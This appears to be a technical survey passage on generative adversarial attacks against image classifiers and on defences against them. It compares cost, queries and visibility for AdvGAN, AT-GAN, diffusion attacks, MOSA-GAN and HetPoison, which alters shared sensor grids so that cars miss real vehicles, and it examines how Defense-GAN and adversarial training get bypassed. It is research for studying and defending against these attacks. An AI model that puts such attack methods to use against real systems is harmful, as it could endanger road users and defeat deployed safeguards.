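Whether an attribute edit changes the correct label depends on what the classifier is supposed to recognise. *Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models* describes a tool that changes one StyleGAN feature at a time and uses a vision-language model to classify each change as relevant or irrelevant to the task. If the classifier detects glasses, an image keeps its label when the eyebrows are edited but gets a new one when the glasses are altered.

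## What the attacks cost and what visibility they buy

An attack that uses a generator can require training the generator, computing each image, querying the target model, and getting access to suitable data and to the target. It may require little of one and a lot of another. AdvGAN produces noise almost instantly, but only after a training run that uses the target's weights. Latent-HSJA works with an existing face generator and doesn't need the target's weights, but it takes thousands of queries per face.

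### Timings for 1,000 images

Xiao et al. and Wang et al. both measured how long different attacks take to produce 1,000 adversarial examples. Wang et al.'s timings, reported in the AT-GAN paper, are for attacks on an MNIST classifier using a single Titan X graphics card.

| Attack | AdvGAN paper | AT-GAN paper |
|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign method | 0.06 s | 0.3 s |
| Projected gradient descent | – | 1.8 s |
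| Latent search of Song and colleagues | – | at least 2.5 minutes |
| Slow optimisation of each image | over 3 hours | – |
| AdvGAN | under 0.01 s | – |
| AT-GAN | – | 0.2 s |

The fast gradient sign method took five times as long in one paper as in the other, so these figures can be compared only within a column and can't show whether AdvGAN is faster than AT-GAN.

Each generator is the fastest attack in its column, but AT-GAN is only a tenth of a second faster per 1,000 images than the fast gradient sign method. That method runs the target model forwards and backwards once, which is about as little work as a gradient attack can do. Against the ordinary version of the network in the timing test, it succeeded only 68.8% of the time, compared with 98.7% for AT-GAN and 100% for projected gradient descent.

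The timings leave out training. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that AdvGAN needs extra time for it, but give no figure.

### When does training pay for itself?

If training takes time $T$, and an image takes $t_b$ with the baseline attack and $t_g$ with the generator, the generator has saved as much time as it cost after

$$N=\frac{T}{t_b-t_g}$$

images. Suppose that training takes five hours, or 18,000 seconds.

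| Generator | Baseline | Time saved per image | Images needed to repay training |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvGAN | slow optimisation | over 10.8 s | at most 1,700 |
| AdvGAN | fast gradient sign method | 0.05–0.06 ms | 300–360 million |
| AT-GAN | latent search | at least 0.15 s | at most 120,000 |
| AT-GAN | projected gradient descent | 1.6 ms | 11 million |
| AT-GAN | fast gradient sign method | 0.1 ms | 180 million |

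Whether AdvGAN is efficient depends almost entirely on the attack it is compared with. An attacker who would otherwise run a slow optimisation for each image recovers the training time within a couple of thousand images. If projected gradient descent would be good enough, the attacker would have to attack every digit in the MNIST test set more than 1,100 times before AT-GAN saved any time.

Few attackers need 11 million images, but adversarial training might. Passing 60,000 digits through a classifier 200 times, with a fresh attack each time, takes 12 million adversarial examples. Xiao and colleagues suggest using AdvGAN for this purpose. But the classifier changes throughout training, so a generator made for an early version may stop working on later ones, and retraining it takes more computation.

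The five hours are an assumption, and the result is proportional to them. With the five and a half days that AdvFaceGAN needed, the 1,700 images in the first row would become about 44,000.

Targeted attacks can multiply the computation required, because AdvGAN needs a separate generator for each wrong label. Xiao and colleagues tested it on 100 ImageNet photographs with random wrong labels. Unless they also fed the label to the generator, that test would have taken about 95 training runs, which would have eliminated any saving in computation.

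AT-GAN compares slightly better with latent search than the table suggests. Both attacks start from an ordinary GAN that can generate examples of a requested class, so only AT-GAN's second stage adds training.

Counting successes instead of attempts also favors the generator, at least where the baseline often fails. After the network from the timing test was adversarially trained on iterative attacks, projected gradient descent succeeded against it 5.9% of the time and AT-GAN 91.4%. Each success then took about 30 milliseconds with projected gradient descent and about 0.2 with AT-GAN, which lowers the break-even point from 11 million images to about 600,000 successes. But AT-GAN had no fixed limit on its pixel changes, and this accounts for part of its apparent efficiency.

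### Queries and data

Queries can cost more than computing time. At the price Na and colleagues quoted for Clarifai's service, a query costs a tenth of a cent. The roughly 805,000 queries that the basic shell search would need for a typical digit would therefore cost about $800, while a 1,000-query search would cost a dollar.

A one-pass generator can also spread its queries over many images. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that an attacker using dynamic distillation queries the target with 10,000 altered images in each of 50 rounds, for a total of 500,000 queries. A search that uses 1,000 queries per image would reach that total after 500 images. Even if computing time didn't matter, the generator would therefore make sense only for an attacker with many images.

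The attacker also needs training images of the right kind. Xiao and colleagues trained their copy of the target on images outside the target's training set, so the attacker does not need the owner's data. The number of images needed varies a lot. NAG, for instance, was far more successful with 10,000 training images than with 1,000.

### A generator that has to meet a deadline

*From Per-Frame Search to Practical Attacks* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a training time for an attack on cars that share sensor data. Each car turns its camera or laser readings into a grid of numbers that describes the road from above, and broadcasts the grid. A receiving car combines the grids from several cars to find objects it can't see itself. The attacker controls one of the cars and alters its broadcast so that the receiver misses real vehicles.

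Earlier attacks of this kind ran a gradient search for every frame. HetPoison instead trains a generator once, in 6 to 16 minutes on a graphics card, against a copy of the receiver's software. The generator then alters each broadcast in 2.0 milliseconds on a small computer built for vehicles and robots, without labels, gradients or queries. On the same computer, a thorough 500-step search took between 2.3 and 28.6 seconds.

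The next table shows the receiver's average precision, which is 1 when the receiver finds every object and reports no false ones. Lower scores mean stronger attacks. The five systems differ in how they translate grids between cars with different sensors.

| System | No attack | One-step search | 500-step search | HetPoison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HEAL | 0.866 | 0.374 | 0.277 | 0.200 |
| STAMP | 0.899 | 0.255 | 0.136 | 0.063 |
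| CodeFilling | 0.876 | 0.863 | 0.800 | 0.709 |
| GenComm | 0.880 | 0.863 | 0.369 | 0.768 |
| UniTrans | 0.882 | 0.263 | 0.062 | 0.128 |

According to Wang, Liu and colleagues, the generator makes up its training time after 70 to 390 frames, or 7 to 39 seconds of driving, compared with the 500-step search. A one-step search takes 6.1 milliseconds on HEAL. The generator is 4.1 milliseconds faster per frame, so it needs about 220,000 frames, or six hours of driving, to make up 15 minutes of training. On GenComm the same calculation gives about 23,000 frames. However, the one-step search is clearly weaker on all five systems, so it is not a full substitute.

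The break-even calculation leaves out the main advantage of speed here, which is meeting the deadline. Cars exchange grids ten times a second, and an alteration that arrives after 100 milliseconds is useless. The 500-step search takes far longer than that, however much computation the attacker is willing to do, so it can't achieve its better scores on GenComm and UniTrans in live traffic.

The generator beats the thorough search on the other three systems because the gradient there was zero for more than 99% of the numbers in the broadcast, which left the search without guidance on how to change them. The search weakened the detection at the centre of each object, but neighbouring grid cells still detected it. The generator is a convolutional network, so it alters whole neighbourhoods at once. When Wang, Liu and colleagues trained a new generator for each frame, it also beat the search on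 all three systems. The generator's advantage in strength therefore comes mostly from the shape of its changes, and its speed comes from reuse across frames.

Access to the target system still matters. A generator trained against STAMP worked almost as well on HEAL as one made for HEAL, lowering the score to 0.204. But on CodeFilling, generators made for other systems left the score at about 0.85, barely lower than without an attack.

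Nobody looks at these grids, so the experiment doesn't measure visibility to people, but it does show what hiding from software can require. HetPoison trains with a discriminator that keeps altered broadcasts similar to normal ones. Leaving it out changed the average precision by at most 0.005 when no defence was present. But against a filter that screens for abnormal broadcasts, the share of objects that the attack removed on STAMP fell from 32.5% to 2.0% without the discriminator. Using the discriminator meant training a second network, but it added no time to the attack itself.

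### Trading success for realism

For photographs that people will see, greater realism seems to make attacks less effective. *Balancing Image Quality and Attack Effectiveness in Computer Vision*, a master's thesis by Areia (2025), presents a generator called MOSA-GAN that lets the user control this trade-off. The generator redraws a photograph, and two discriminators evaluate the result. One assesses whether it looks real, and the other rewards traces of an existing attack, which it has learned from images altered by that attack. The user sets how much each discriminator counts.

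Areia trained the system on photographs of ten dog breeds, with four existing attacks at five strengths, and tested the results on five classifiers. The table shows averages of the detailed results. MOSA-GAN's final setting has weights of 0.65 and 0.35.

| Weight on realism | Weight on attack | Fooling rate | FID | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0 | 34% | 23 | 0.16 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 62% | 28 | 0.21 |
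| 0.65 | 0.35 | 76% | 37 | 0.26 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 82% | 44 | 0.39 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 88% | 51 | 0.49 |

Each step towards a higher fooling rate made the images worse on both measures. Making the images more realistic lowered the fooling rate but didn't add computing time, because changing the weights doesn't change how much computation the networks do.

Two of these fooling rates are less impressive than they look. The generator changed the label of a third of the photographs even with no weight on the attack, so redrawing alone accounts for much of the effect. An earlier generator in the same thesis had fooling rates of 87% to 91%, but Areia found its images often unrecognisable, with little more than silhouettes and colours left. A classifier that guesses at random among ten labels is wrong 90% of the time, so rates that high are what one would expect from images with no recognisable content.

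The thesis's abstract reports a fooling rate of 89.63%, an LPIPS of 0.23 and an FID of 0.25 for MOSA-GAN. The fooling rate is a peak, and the average is 74.4% in the text and 76% in the detailed results. The actual FID is about 25, because Areia divided it by 100 for the charts. Stronger starting attacks mostly raised the fooling rate but also made the images worse, so the best fooling rate and the best quality scores probably come from different images.

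The detailed results are also oddly regular. For all 20 combinations of attack and classifier, the fooling rate with weights of 0.25 and 0.75 is between 1.079 and 1.082 times the rate for MOSA-GAN. Separately trained networks would normally vary much more. The direction of the trade-off is plausible, but its size needs an independent test.

MOSA-GAN's second discriminator learns from images that other attacks have altered, so the attacker has to run those attacks on thousands of photographs before training can start.

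### Must a less visible attack cost more?

A tighter limit on visible change can only lower the best success rate an attack could reach, because it rules out some images and adds none. But real attacks fall short of that rate, so a better search may improve success without making the changes easier to see.

*Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) provides a clearer test of this than MOSA-GAN does. The attack partly turns a photograph into noise, then uses Stable Diffusion, a public image generator, to remove the noise in five steps. Before the first step and after each one, the attack tries small changes to the latent code, queries the target with the decoded images, and keeps a change that makes a wrong label more probable. The target has to return its probabilities, not just a label.

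They also tried two ways of steering the denoising itself. One pushes the image towards the target's second most likely label and takes five extra queries. The other searches for a slightly altered text prompt that helps the attack and takes about 300. The next table covers their most effective method, along with one pixel attack and four older diffusion attacks. Accuracy is the average share of 1,000 ImageNet photographs that eleven classifiers still label correctly, and the times are for one image with ResNet-50 on an L40 graphics card.

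| Attack | Accuracy | FID | LPIPS | Seconds per image | Maximum queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.4% | 57.8 | – | – | – |
| PI-FGSM (pixel noise) | 44.3% | 94.0 | – | 0.09 | 0 |
| DiffAttack | 39.4% | 65.4 | 0.143 | 18.3 | 0 |
| ACA | 38.6% | 64.8 | 0.386 | 115.3 | 0 |
| NatADiff | 34.3% | 66.1 | no original | 90.3 | 0 |
| APA-GC | 17.7% | 72.0 | 0.220 | 82.9 | 0 |
| New attack | 21.3% | 59.4 | 0.108 | 10.3 | 360 |
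| New attack, second-choice label | 14.6% | 62.8 | 0.133 | 10.3 | 365 |
| New attack, prompt search | 15.4% | 60.1 | 0.111 | 22.4 | 665 |
| New attack, more queries | 12.1% | 59.6 | 0.107 | 12.2 | 720 |

The two kinds of steering make the attack about equally strong. Aiming for the second-choice label adds almost no computation but makes the change more visible. Searching for a prompt keeps the image closer to the original, but it doubles the computing time and nearly doubles the number of queries.

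In the last row, giving the basic attack twice as many queries made it stronger than either steered version, with no increase in LPIPS and less than two extra seconds. An attacker able to make 720 queries therefore did not face the trade-off between cost and visibility that the other rows suggest. Chen and colleagues found that prompt search was the better use of extra queries for some of their weaker methods, so this result depends on the search.

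Across different attacks, how long an attack takes is barely related to how visible its changes are. ACA is the slowest attack in the table and changes photographs far more than DiffAttack does, at nearly the same accuracy. In the examples Chen and colleagues show, it inserts an extra aircraft.

The comparison is not entirely fair to the older attacks, because they make their images against a substitute model and send no queries to the target, while the new attack adapts each image to its target. Chen and colleagues also relied on automatic measures of quality, so we cannot tell from the table how many people would notice the changes or see a different class.

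### GANs and diffusion models

Diffusion attacks mostly remove the need for training, because one public model, unlike most GANs, can generate almost any kind of object. An attacker who has a suitable diffusion model can start on the first photograph immediately.

The new attack takes 10.3 seconds per image, so 1,000 images take almost three hours, nearly as long as the slow optimisation that Xiao and colleagues used as a baseline in 2018. If a one-pass generator took five hours to train and could match the attack's results, it would save time overall after about 1,750 images. Nobody has shown that a generator could match those results, since Chen and colleagues did not test a trained GAN.

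A GAN is also faster to search with, because it generates a finished image in one pass, while a diffusion model needs several. Chen and colleagues measured the time this adds by testing a version of their diffusion attack that finished denoising before every query. That version took 46.5 seconds per image to bring ResNet-50's accuracy to 20.9%, while the normal version, which queried with partly denoised images, took 10.3 seconds to bring it to 21.6%.

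The closest thing to a direct comparison is their test of Latent-HSJA, which they moved from StyleGAN2 to the diffusion model's latent codes. With 360 queries, ResNet-50 still labelled 37.9% of the images correctly, compared with 20.8% for the new attack. More queries brought the images closer to the originals but raised the accuracy to 45.2%. Latent-HSJA leaves its images right on the decision boundary, and rounding the pixel values to save a file often returned them to the correct class. This weakness comes from the search, so it would probably affect a GAN too. Latent-HSJA also uses only labels, so it has less information than the new attack.

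Image quality is even harder to compare. Although lower FID is better, MOSA-GAN's 37 and the new diffusion attack's 59.4 cannot be used to rank the attacks, because the unaltered photographs in the diffusion experiment already score 57.8. *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* provides better evidence with a human check, in which diffusion models did better than GANs.

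The last table compares the families for an attacker who uses public generators where they exist.

| Family | Training | Work per image | Access to the target | What people may notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent search around a photograph | none if a suitable generator exists | hundreds to hundreds of thousands of generated images | queries | details lost in inversion, altered shapes |
| Images from scratch | a GAN that draws the requested class | hundreds of gradient steps or queries, often with restarts | weights, or queries for some methods | a badly drawn or wrong class |
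| One-pass generator | a new generator for each target, sometimes for each label | one pass | weights, or a copy made with queries, during training only | faint noise, or flaws in a generated image |
| Universal perturbation | a new generator for each target | adding a stored pattern | weights of the target or a similar model, during training only | the same texture in every image |
| Attribute edit | none or little if an editing network exists | gradient steps through the editor and a classifier | weights of the target or a similar model | an obvious but ordinary change, editing flaws |
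| Diffusion attack | none with a public model | several denoising steps, about 10 to 115 seconds in the tests above | a similar model, or hundreds of queries | altered textures, sometimes new objects |

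## Defences and how far they reach

Adversarial training teaches a classifier to answer correctly on attacked versions of its training images. Mądry and colleagues write it as a minimax problem:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big].$$

The inner maximisation is the attack, which searches the allowed set $S$ for the perturbation $\delta$ that raises the loss $L$ most. The outer minimisation adjusts the weights $\theta$ to keep the loss low even under this perturbation. In practice, each training step perturbs a batch of images with projected gradient descent, then updates the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed images.

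If the worst loss over $S$ is small enough for an image, no perturbation in $S$ can fool the classifier on it. Adversarial training doesn't prove that the worst loss is this small, because a gradient search may miss the worst perturbation. The formula also excludes the loss outside $S$, so training doesn't constrain the classifier there. On MNIST, $S$ usually lets each pixel value change by up to 0.3, so even moving a pen stroke one pixel sideways falls outside it.

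Accuracy can drop abruptly when an attack exceeds the budget. *Robustifying Models Against Adversarial Attacks by Langevin Dynamics* (2018) used projected gradient descent to test an adversarially trained network from *mnist challenge*, a public contest described below. The network's accuracy was 93.71% with a budget of 0.3 and 0.02% with a budget of 0.4. *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with $L_1$-based Adversarial Examples* (Sharma and Chen, 2017) measured the total change to an image instead of the greatest change to a pixel. In one of its tests, 99% of attacks succeeded, and the greatest change to a pixel averaged 0.99. *Structure-Preserving Transformation* (2018) used an attack with no limit on pixel changes, which lowered the network's accuracy to 9.79%, about the rate expected from guessing.

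Latent searches and attribute edits are not bound by a limit on pixel changes, which is why Song and colleagues could still fool adversarially trained models. AdvGAN keeps its changes within such a limit, so adversarial training should work against it.

### AdvGAN against defended models

Xiao and colleagues tested AdvGAN against three kinds of adversarial training. One used the fast gradient sign method, one added examples made against other networks, and one used projected gradient descent. The table gives the range of AdvGAN's success rates across the three.

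| Classifier | Fast gradient sign method | Slow optimisation | AdvGAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, model A | 1.6–4.4% | 3.0–4.6% | 5.6–8.0% |
| MNIST, model B | 2.7–9.0% | 3.0–4.5% | 5.8–7.2% |
| MNIST, model C | 1.6–2.7% | 1.9–3.0% | 12.6–18.7% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | 10.0–22.8% | 10.3–21.4% | 14.3–29.5% |
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet | 4.7–14.9% | 7.6–13.9% | 13.9–20.8% |

AdvGAN had the highest success rate on 14 of the 15 defended models. The exception was model B trained on projected gradient descent, where the fast gradient sign method succeeded 9.0% of the time and AdvGAN 6.6%.

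The attacker in this experiment did not know about the defence. Xiao and colleagues made all the adversarial examples against the undefended classifier and then tested them on the defended one. The experiment therefore measures transfer from one set of weights to another. An attacker who knew about the defence could have trained the generator against the defended model.

In the black-box version, AdvGAN trained against a local copy of model B and succeeded on 10.3% to 12.2% of attempts against the defended versions. This is higher than its success rate with full access to the undefended model B. The copy had model C's architecture, and noise made against that architecture may transfer better.

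Some of the CIFAR-10 successes may be images that the network would have misclassified without an attack. All three attacks did best against the ResNet trained on projected gradient descent, which is supposed to be the strongest defence. This kind of training often lowers accuracy on unaltered images, and in a later experiment, described below, a network trained this way misclassified 21% of them. If Xiao and colleagues counted every wrong answer as a success, such errors could account for much of the 29.5%.

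### The MNIST challenge

Mądry and colleagues also invited researchers to attack one of their networks in *mnist challenge* (2017). They published the architecture and training code but kept the weights secret. Entrants altered the 10,000 MNIST test images by at most 0.3 per pixel and sent them in, so they could not query the network while preparing an attack.

AdvGAN lowered the network's accuracy to 92.76% and was first when this part of the contest closed in October 2017. The runner-up, which ran projected gradient descent against three adversarially trained copies of the network, lowered it to 93.54%, a difference of 78 images out of 10,000.

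A later black-box attack, in *There are No Bit Parts for Sign Bits in Black-Box Attacks* (2019), lowered the accuracy to 91.47%. Unlike the 2017 entrants, it could query the network up to 5,000 times per image, and it needed 233 queries on average to succeed.

With full access to a public network trained in the same way, AdvGAN lowered accuracy to 88.93%, compared with 93.66% for projected gradient descent in Xiao and colleagues' test. Much of this lead probably came from a weak baseline. After the organisers released the secret network's weights, 100 steps of projected gradient descent lowered its accuracy to 92.52%, and repeating the attack from 50 random starting points lowered it to 89.62%. The best later attack, submitted in August 2021, lowered it to 88.00%. Nearly four years of work therefore lowered accuracy by less than two more percentage points, which fits the conjecture that gradient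 attacks cannot do much better than a thorough run of projected gradient descent.

Xiao and colleagues described AdvGAN as effective under defences, meaning that it usually succeeded more often than two other attacks. All three mostly failed, and AdvGAN did not break adversarial training. Its success rate against the Wide ResNet fell from 99.3% without a defence to at most 20.8% with one.

### Projecting images onto a generator's range

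A defender can also use a GAN to clean images before classifying them. Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa (2018), in *Defense-GAN*, train a generator $G$ on unaltered images. For each image $x$ that arrives, the defence searches for the latent code

$$z^*=\arg\min_z\|G(z)-x\|_2^2$$

and gives the classifier $G(z^*)$ instead of $x$. This is inversion, used here for defence. The set of all images that $G$ can produce is its range, and replacing $x$ with the nearest image in it is a projection onto that range. The generator has learned to draw digits, not adversarial noise, so the projection should keep the digit and drop the noise. It works with any classifier and does not assume a particular attack.

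The defence runs 200 gradient steps from each of 10 random codes and keeps the best result. More steps are not always better, because a close enough reconstruction starts to include the noise.

The idea has an obvious weakness against latent search. If the attacker uses the same generator to make an image $x'=G(z')$ that fools the classifier, the nearest image in the range is $x'$ itself, so a perfect projection returns it unchanged. If the defender uses a separate GAN trained on the same data, its range would be slightly different and the projection would move the image a little. But that generator can probably produce much the same odd pen stroke, so the classifier may well still make the mistake. *Generative Models for Security* (2021) also warns that images made by generative models may defeat this kind of defence, because such images do not rely on added noise.

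Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, showed that the generator's range contains images that are close to real MNIST digits but fool the classifier. Fooling it this way took an average $L_2$ change of about 2.1, compared with 1.45 for ordinary pixel noise. These images failed against the real Defense-GAN. Its search for a code is only approximate, so it returned a slightly different image, which the classifier labelled correctly.

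They then used an attack designed for defences that are hard to differentiate. It runs the projection normally but computes the gradient as if the projection had returned its input unchanged. This lowered Defense-GAN's accuracy to 55%. *Adversarially Robust Classification by Conditional Generative Model Inversion* (2022) reports that Defense-GAN's accuracy on Fashion-MNIST was 26.61% under the same kind of attack, compared with 85.2% under ordinary projected gradient descent.

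Jalal, Ilyas and colleagues (2017), in *The Robust Manifold Defense*, went back to latent search and allowed for the imperfect projection. For an image $x$ with true label $y$, their attack solves

$$\max_z\;\mathbb{E}_\tau\Big[\mathcal{L}\Big(C\Big(G(z)+\sigma\frac{\tau}{\|\tau\|_2}\Big),\,y\Big)\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|G(z)-x\|_2\le 4.0,$$

where $C$ is the classifier, $\tau$ is random noise, $\sigma$ sets its size, and $\mathcal{L}$ is high when the classifier prefers a wrong label. Averaging over the noise favours images whose neighbours are also misclassified, so the attack still works if Defense-GAN returns a neighbour. Accuracy fell to 3% with the settings that Athalye and colleagues had used, and to 5% with the original ones.

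This test allows a large $L_2$ change of 4.0, enough to turn 16 pixels from black to white. That could alter the digit that people see, so some of the attack's successes may not be real mistakes by the classifier. Even so, Defense-GAN offers little protection from an attacker who knows about it.

*Robustifying Models Against Adversarial Attacks by Langevin Dynamics*, which tested the challenge network at a budget of 0.4, proposes cleaning images differently, by moving each one towards more typical images in many small, noisy steps. With this cleaning, the challenge network kept 80.65% accuracy at that budget against an attack adapted to the cleaning. This suggests that cleaning can sometimes help outside the budget used in training, though the designers of a defence do not always test it as hard as others do. Athalye and colleagues bypassed seven of the nine defences they examined from ICLR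 2018.

### Training on latent-space examples

If latent search finds images outside the pixel budget, a defender can run the same search during training. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, use an encoder $E$ and a decoder $G$, trained with a discriminator, to look for images that the classifier gets wrong:

$$\max_{\|\zeta\|_\infty\le\eta} L\big(\theta,\,G(E(x)+\zeta),\,y\big).$$

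This has the same form as the inner problem of adversarial training, but the perturbation $\zeta$ applies to the latent code. Stutz and colleagues train a separate encoder and decoder for each class, so that the altered image should keep its label. They let each of the ten numbers in a code change by up to 0.3.

Training on these examples made the classifier more accurate on ordinary test images. Stutz and colleagues explain that a realistic image the classifier gets wrong is an ordinary error that happens not to be in the test set. Finding such images and training on them works much like collecting more data.

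Latent-space training should protect much less against pixel attacks than against latent-space attacks. Realistic images form a thin surface, or manifold, within the space of all possible images. Using synthetic letters, for which they knew this surface exactly, Stutz and colleagues altered images with projected gradient descent and found the nearest point on the surface to each result. That point was almost always the original image, so the attack had pushed the image off the surface at nearly a right angle. Latent-space training only covers movement along the surface, so it doesn't train the classifier on such changes. When Stutz and colleagues improved accuracy by adding training data, robustness to pixel attacks did not get worse, so accuracy and robustness need not conflict.

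Jalal and colleagues combined the two kinds of training. They searched for pairs of latent codes whose images are nearly identical but which the classifier labels differently. Neither image has to resemble a training example. Starting from an adversarially trained MNIST network, they took one training step to bring its outputs closer together within each of 50 such pairs, then ran five more epochs of ordinary adversarial training, and repeated both stages about ten times. The table below shows the accuracy of three networks, all trained with an $L_2$ budget of 1.5, under 100 steps of projected gradient descent. TRADES is another form of adversarial training.

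| $L_2$ budget of the attack | Adversarial training | TRADES | With latent pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 89.87% | 91.82% | 96.25% |
| 2.5 | 75.90% | 68.86% | 95.16% |

The first network had become fully robust on its training images but only about 90% robust on test images. Jalal and colleagues suggest that the generated pairs helped because they did not come from the training set.

The second row looks too good to be true, because raising the budget lowered the accuracy of the other two networks by 14 and 23 percentage points but that of the new one by only about one. The extra training may have made gradients less useful to the attack without removing the adversarial examples. An attack that does not need gradients could show whether this happened.

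This training also needs a good generator. Jalal and colleagues found that using too many generated pairs made the classifier learn flaws in the generator's images. Stutz and colleagues had a similar problem with faces, where the decoder limited the quality of the examples.

### Robustness measured in latent space

Buzhinsky, Nerinovsky and Tripakis (2020), in *Metrics and Methods for Robustness Evaluation of Neural Networks with Generative Models*, use latent search as a measuring tool. The simplest of their measures is the classifier's accuracy on generated images,

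$$\Pr_{i,\,z}\big[f(G_i(z))=i\big],$$

where $G_i$ is a generator for class $i$. Others measure accuracy after random or worst-case changes to the code, or the smallest latent change that produces an error. They choose the changes so that the altered code remains plausible.

One study compared five classifiers, some of them adversarially trained, on each of three image datasets. Higher accuracy on ordinary images was linked to greater robustness against latent changes, but not against pixel attacks. This agrees with the findings of Stutz and colleagues, and with the small gain in latent-space robustness that Fawzi and colleagues measured after adversarial training.

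With adversarial training, the smallest latent change that fooled the classifier produced an image that looked less like the original. An attacker can still find an error just as close in latent space, but people are more likely to notice the change.

Latent distances depend on the generator, so scores from different generators are not comparable. These measures also rely on $G_i$ always generating samples of class $i$, which it sometimes fails to do.

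### A generator for cheaper training

Adversarial training is slow because it computes new adversarial examples for every batch, often with ten gradient steps. The Universal Adversarial Augmenter, the generator from *The Power of Many* that trains against networks with random weights, replaces these steps with a single pass through the generator. Wang and colleagues train it for ten epochs and then freeze it. Since it is not tied to one classifier, it should remain effective as the classifier being trained changes.

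They compared it with adversarial training on CIFAR-10, using a Wide ResNet and one graphics card. They also combined the augmenter with existing ways of varying the training images. Random erasing blanks out part of an image, while AugMix and RandAugment apply mixtures or sequences of ordinary edits.

| Training | Unaltered images | Fast gradient sign method | Projected gradient descent | Time |
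|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 78.54% | 48.95% | 68.00% | 10 h 43 min |
| Augmenter, random erasing, AugMix | 92.29% | 54.62% | 48.83% | 6 h 59 min |
| Augmenter, RandAugment | 91.36% | 46.93% | 33.61% | 2 h 2 min |

The augmenter saves between 35% and 81% of the time, if these figures include training the generator, and the classifier loses much less accuracy on unaltered images. The generator accounts for only part of the robustness. Without it, random erasing and AugMix already gave 33.58% accuracy under projected gradient descent, while the augmenter alone gave 25.06%. Soft labels, which assign slightly less than full probability to the correct class, also contribute. Adding them to RandAugment raised accuracy under the fast gradient sign method from 6.37% to 43.48%.

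The robustness figures are doubtful. At the same perturbation budget, projected gradient descent should lower accuracy at least as much as the fast gradient sign method. Yet the adversarially trained network kept 68.00% accuracy against projected gradient descent and only 48.95% against the fast gradient sign method. The same reversal occurred for nearly every method tested on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. The projected gradient descent attack was probably too weak or used a smaller budget. Mądry and colleagues had reported 46% for their own CIFAR-10 network against their strongest attacks, so 68% is suspiciously high. The saving in time will remain better established than the robustness until someone repeats the test with stronger attacks.

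The tests also included rotations and other ordinary distortions, but none used a latent search or a trained generator. They do not show whether a classifier trained with one generator resists attacks from another.

### Defences against universal noise

A universal perturbation has to work on many images at once, which makes it easier to defend against. Chaubey, Agrawal and colleagues, in *Universal Adversarial Perturbations: A Survey*, describe a way of comparing the risks. Let $\rho_{\text{exp}}$ be a classifier's average loss on unaltered images, $\rho_{\text{uni}}$ its average loss under the worst single pattern, and $\rho_{\text{adv}}$ its average loss when every image gets its own worst perturbation. With the same budget,

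$$\rho_{\text{exp}}\le\rho_{\text{uni}}\le\rho_{\text{adv}}.$$

The second inequality holds because an attacker who can choose separate noise for each image can also choose the same noise for all of them. Ordinary adversarial training therefore also protects against universal noise, but it has the drawbacks of defending against a stronger attacker.

Universal adversarial training looks for one pattern instead:

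$$\min_\theta\max_{\|v\|\le\epsilon}\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N L(\theta,\,x_i+v,\,y_i).$$

The pattern $v$ carries over from one batch to the next, so it needs only one small update each time. A more efficient version updates the pattern and the classifier from the same gradient computation, so it needs almost no more compute than ordinary training. But the protection is narrow, because a low $\rho_{\text{uni}}$ puts no limit on $\rho_{\text{adv}}$. A one-pass generator such as AdvGAN's could still fool the classifier with noise made for each image.

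Shared adversarial training falls between ordinary and universal adversarial training. It divides each batch into groups and finds one perturbation for each group. With groups of one, it is the same as ordinary adversarial training, and larger groups make it more like universal adversarial training.

The Perturbation Rectifying Network tries to subtract the noise from the image without changing the classifier. A detector selects either the original image or the cleaned one for the classifier, based on what the network would remove. The network learns from known universal perturbations and synthetic variations on them. An attacker could use a generator such as NAG to produce many different patterns to try against this defence.

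These defences were tested against attackers with different amounts of knowledge. In shared adversarial training, the researchers computed new universal perturbations against the defended classifier and found that they had to be more visible to succeed. Universal adversarial training also updates its pattern against the current classifier throughout training, but this is not the same as attacking the finished model separately. For the rectifying network, the survey describes no attack that takes the defence into account. The cleaning step is a neural network, so an attacker with its weights could compute gradients through it and look for a pattern that survives the cleaning.
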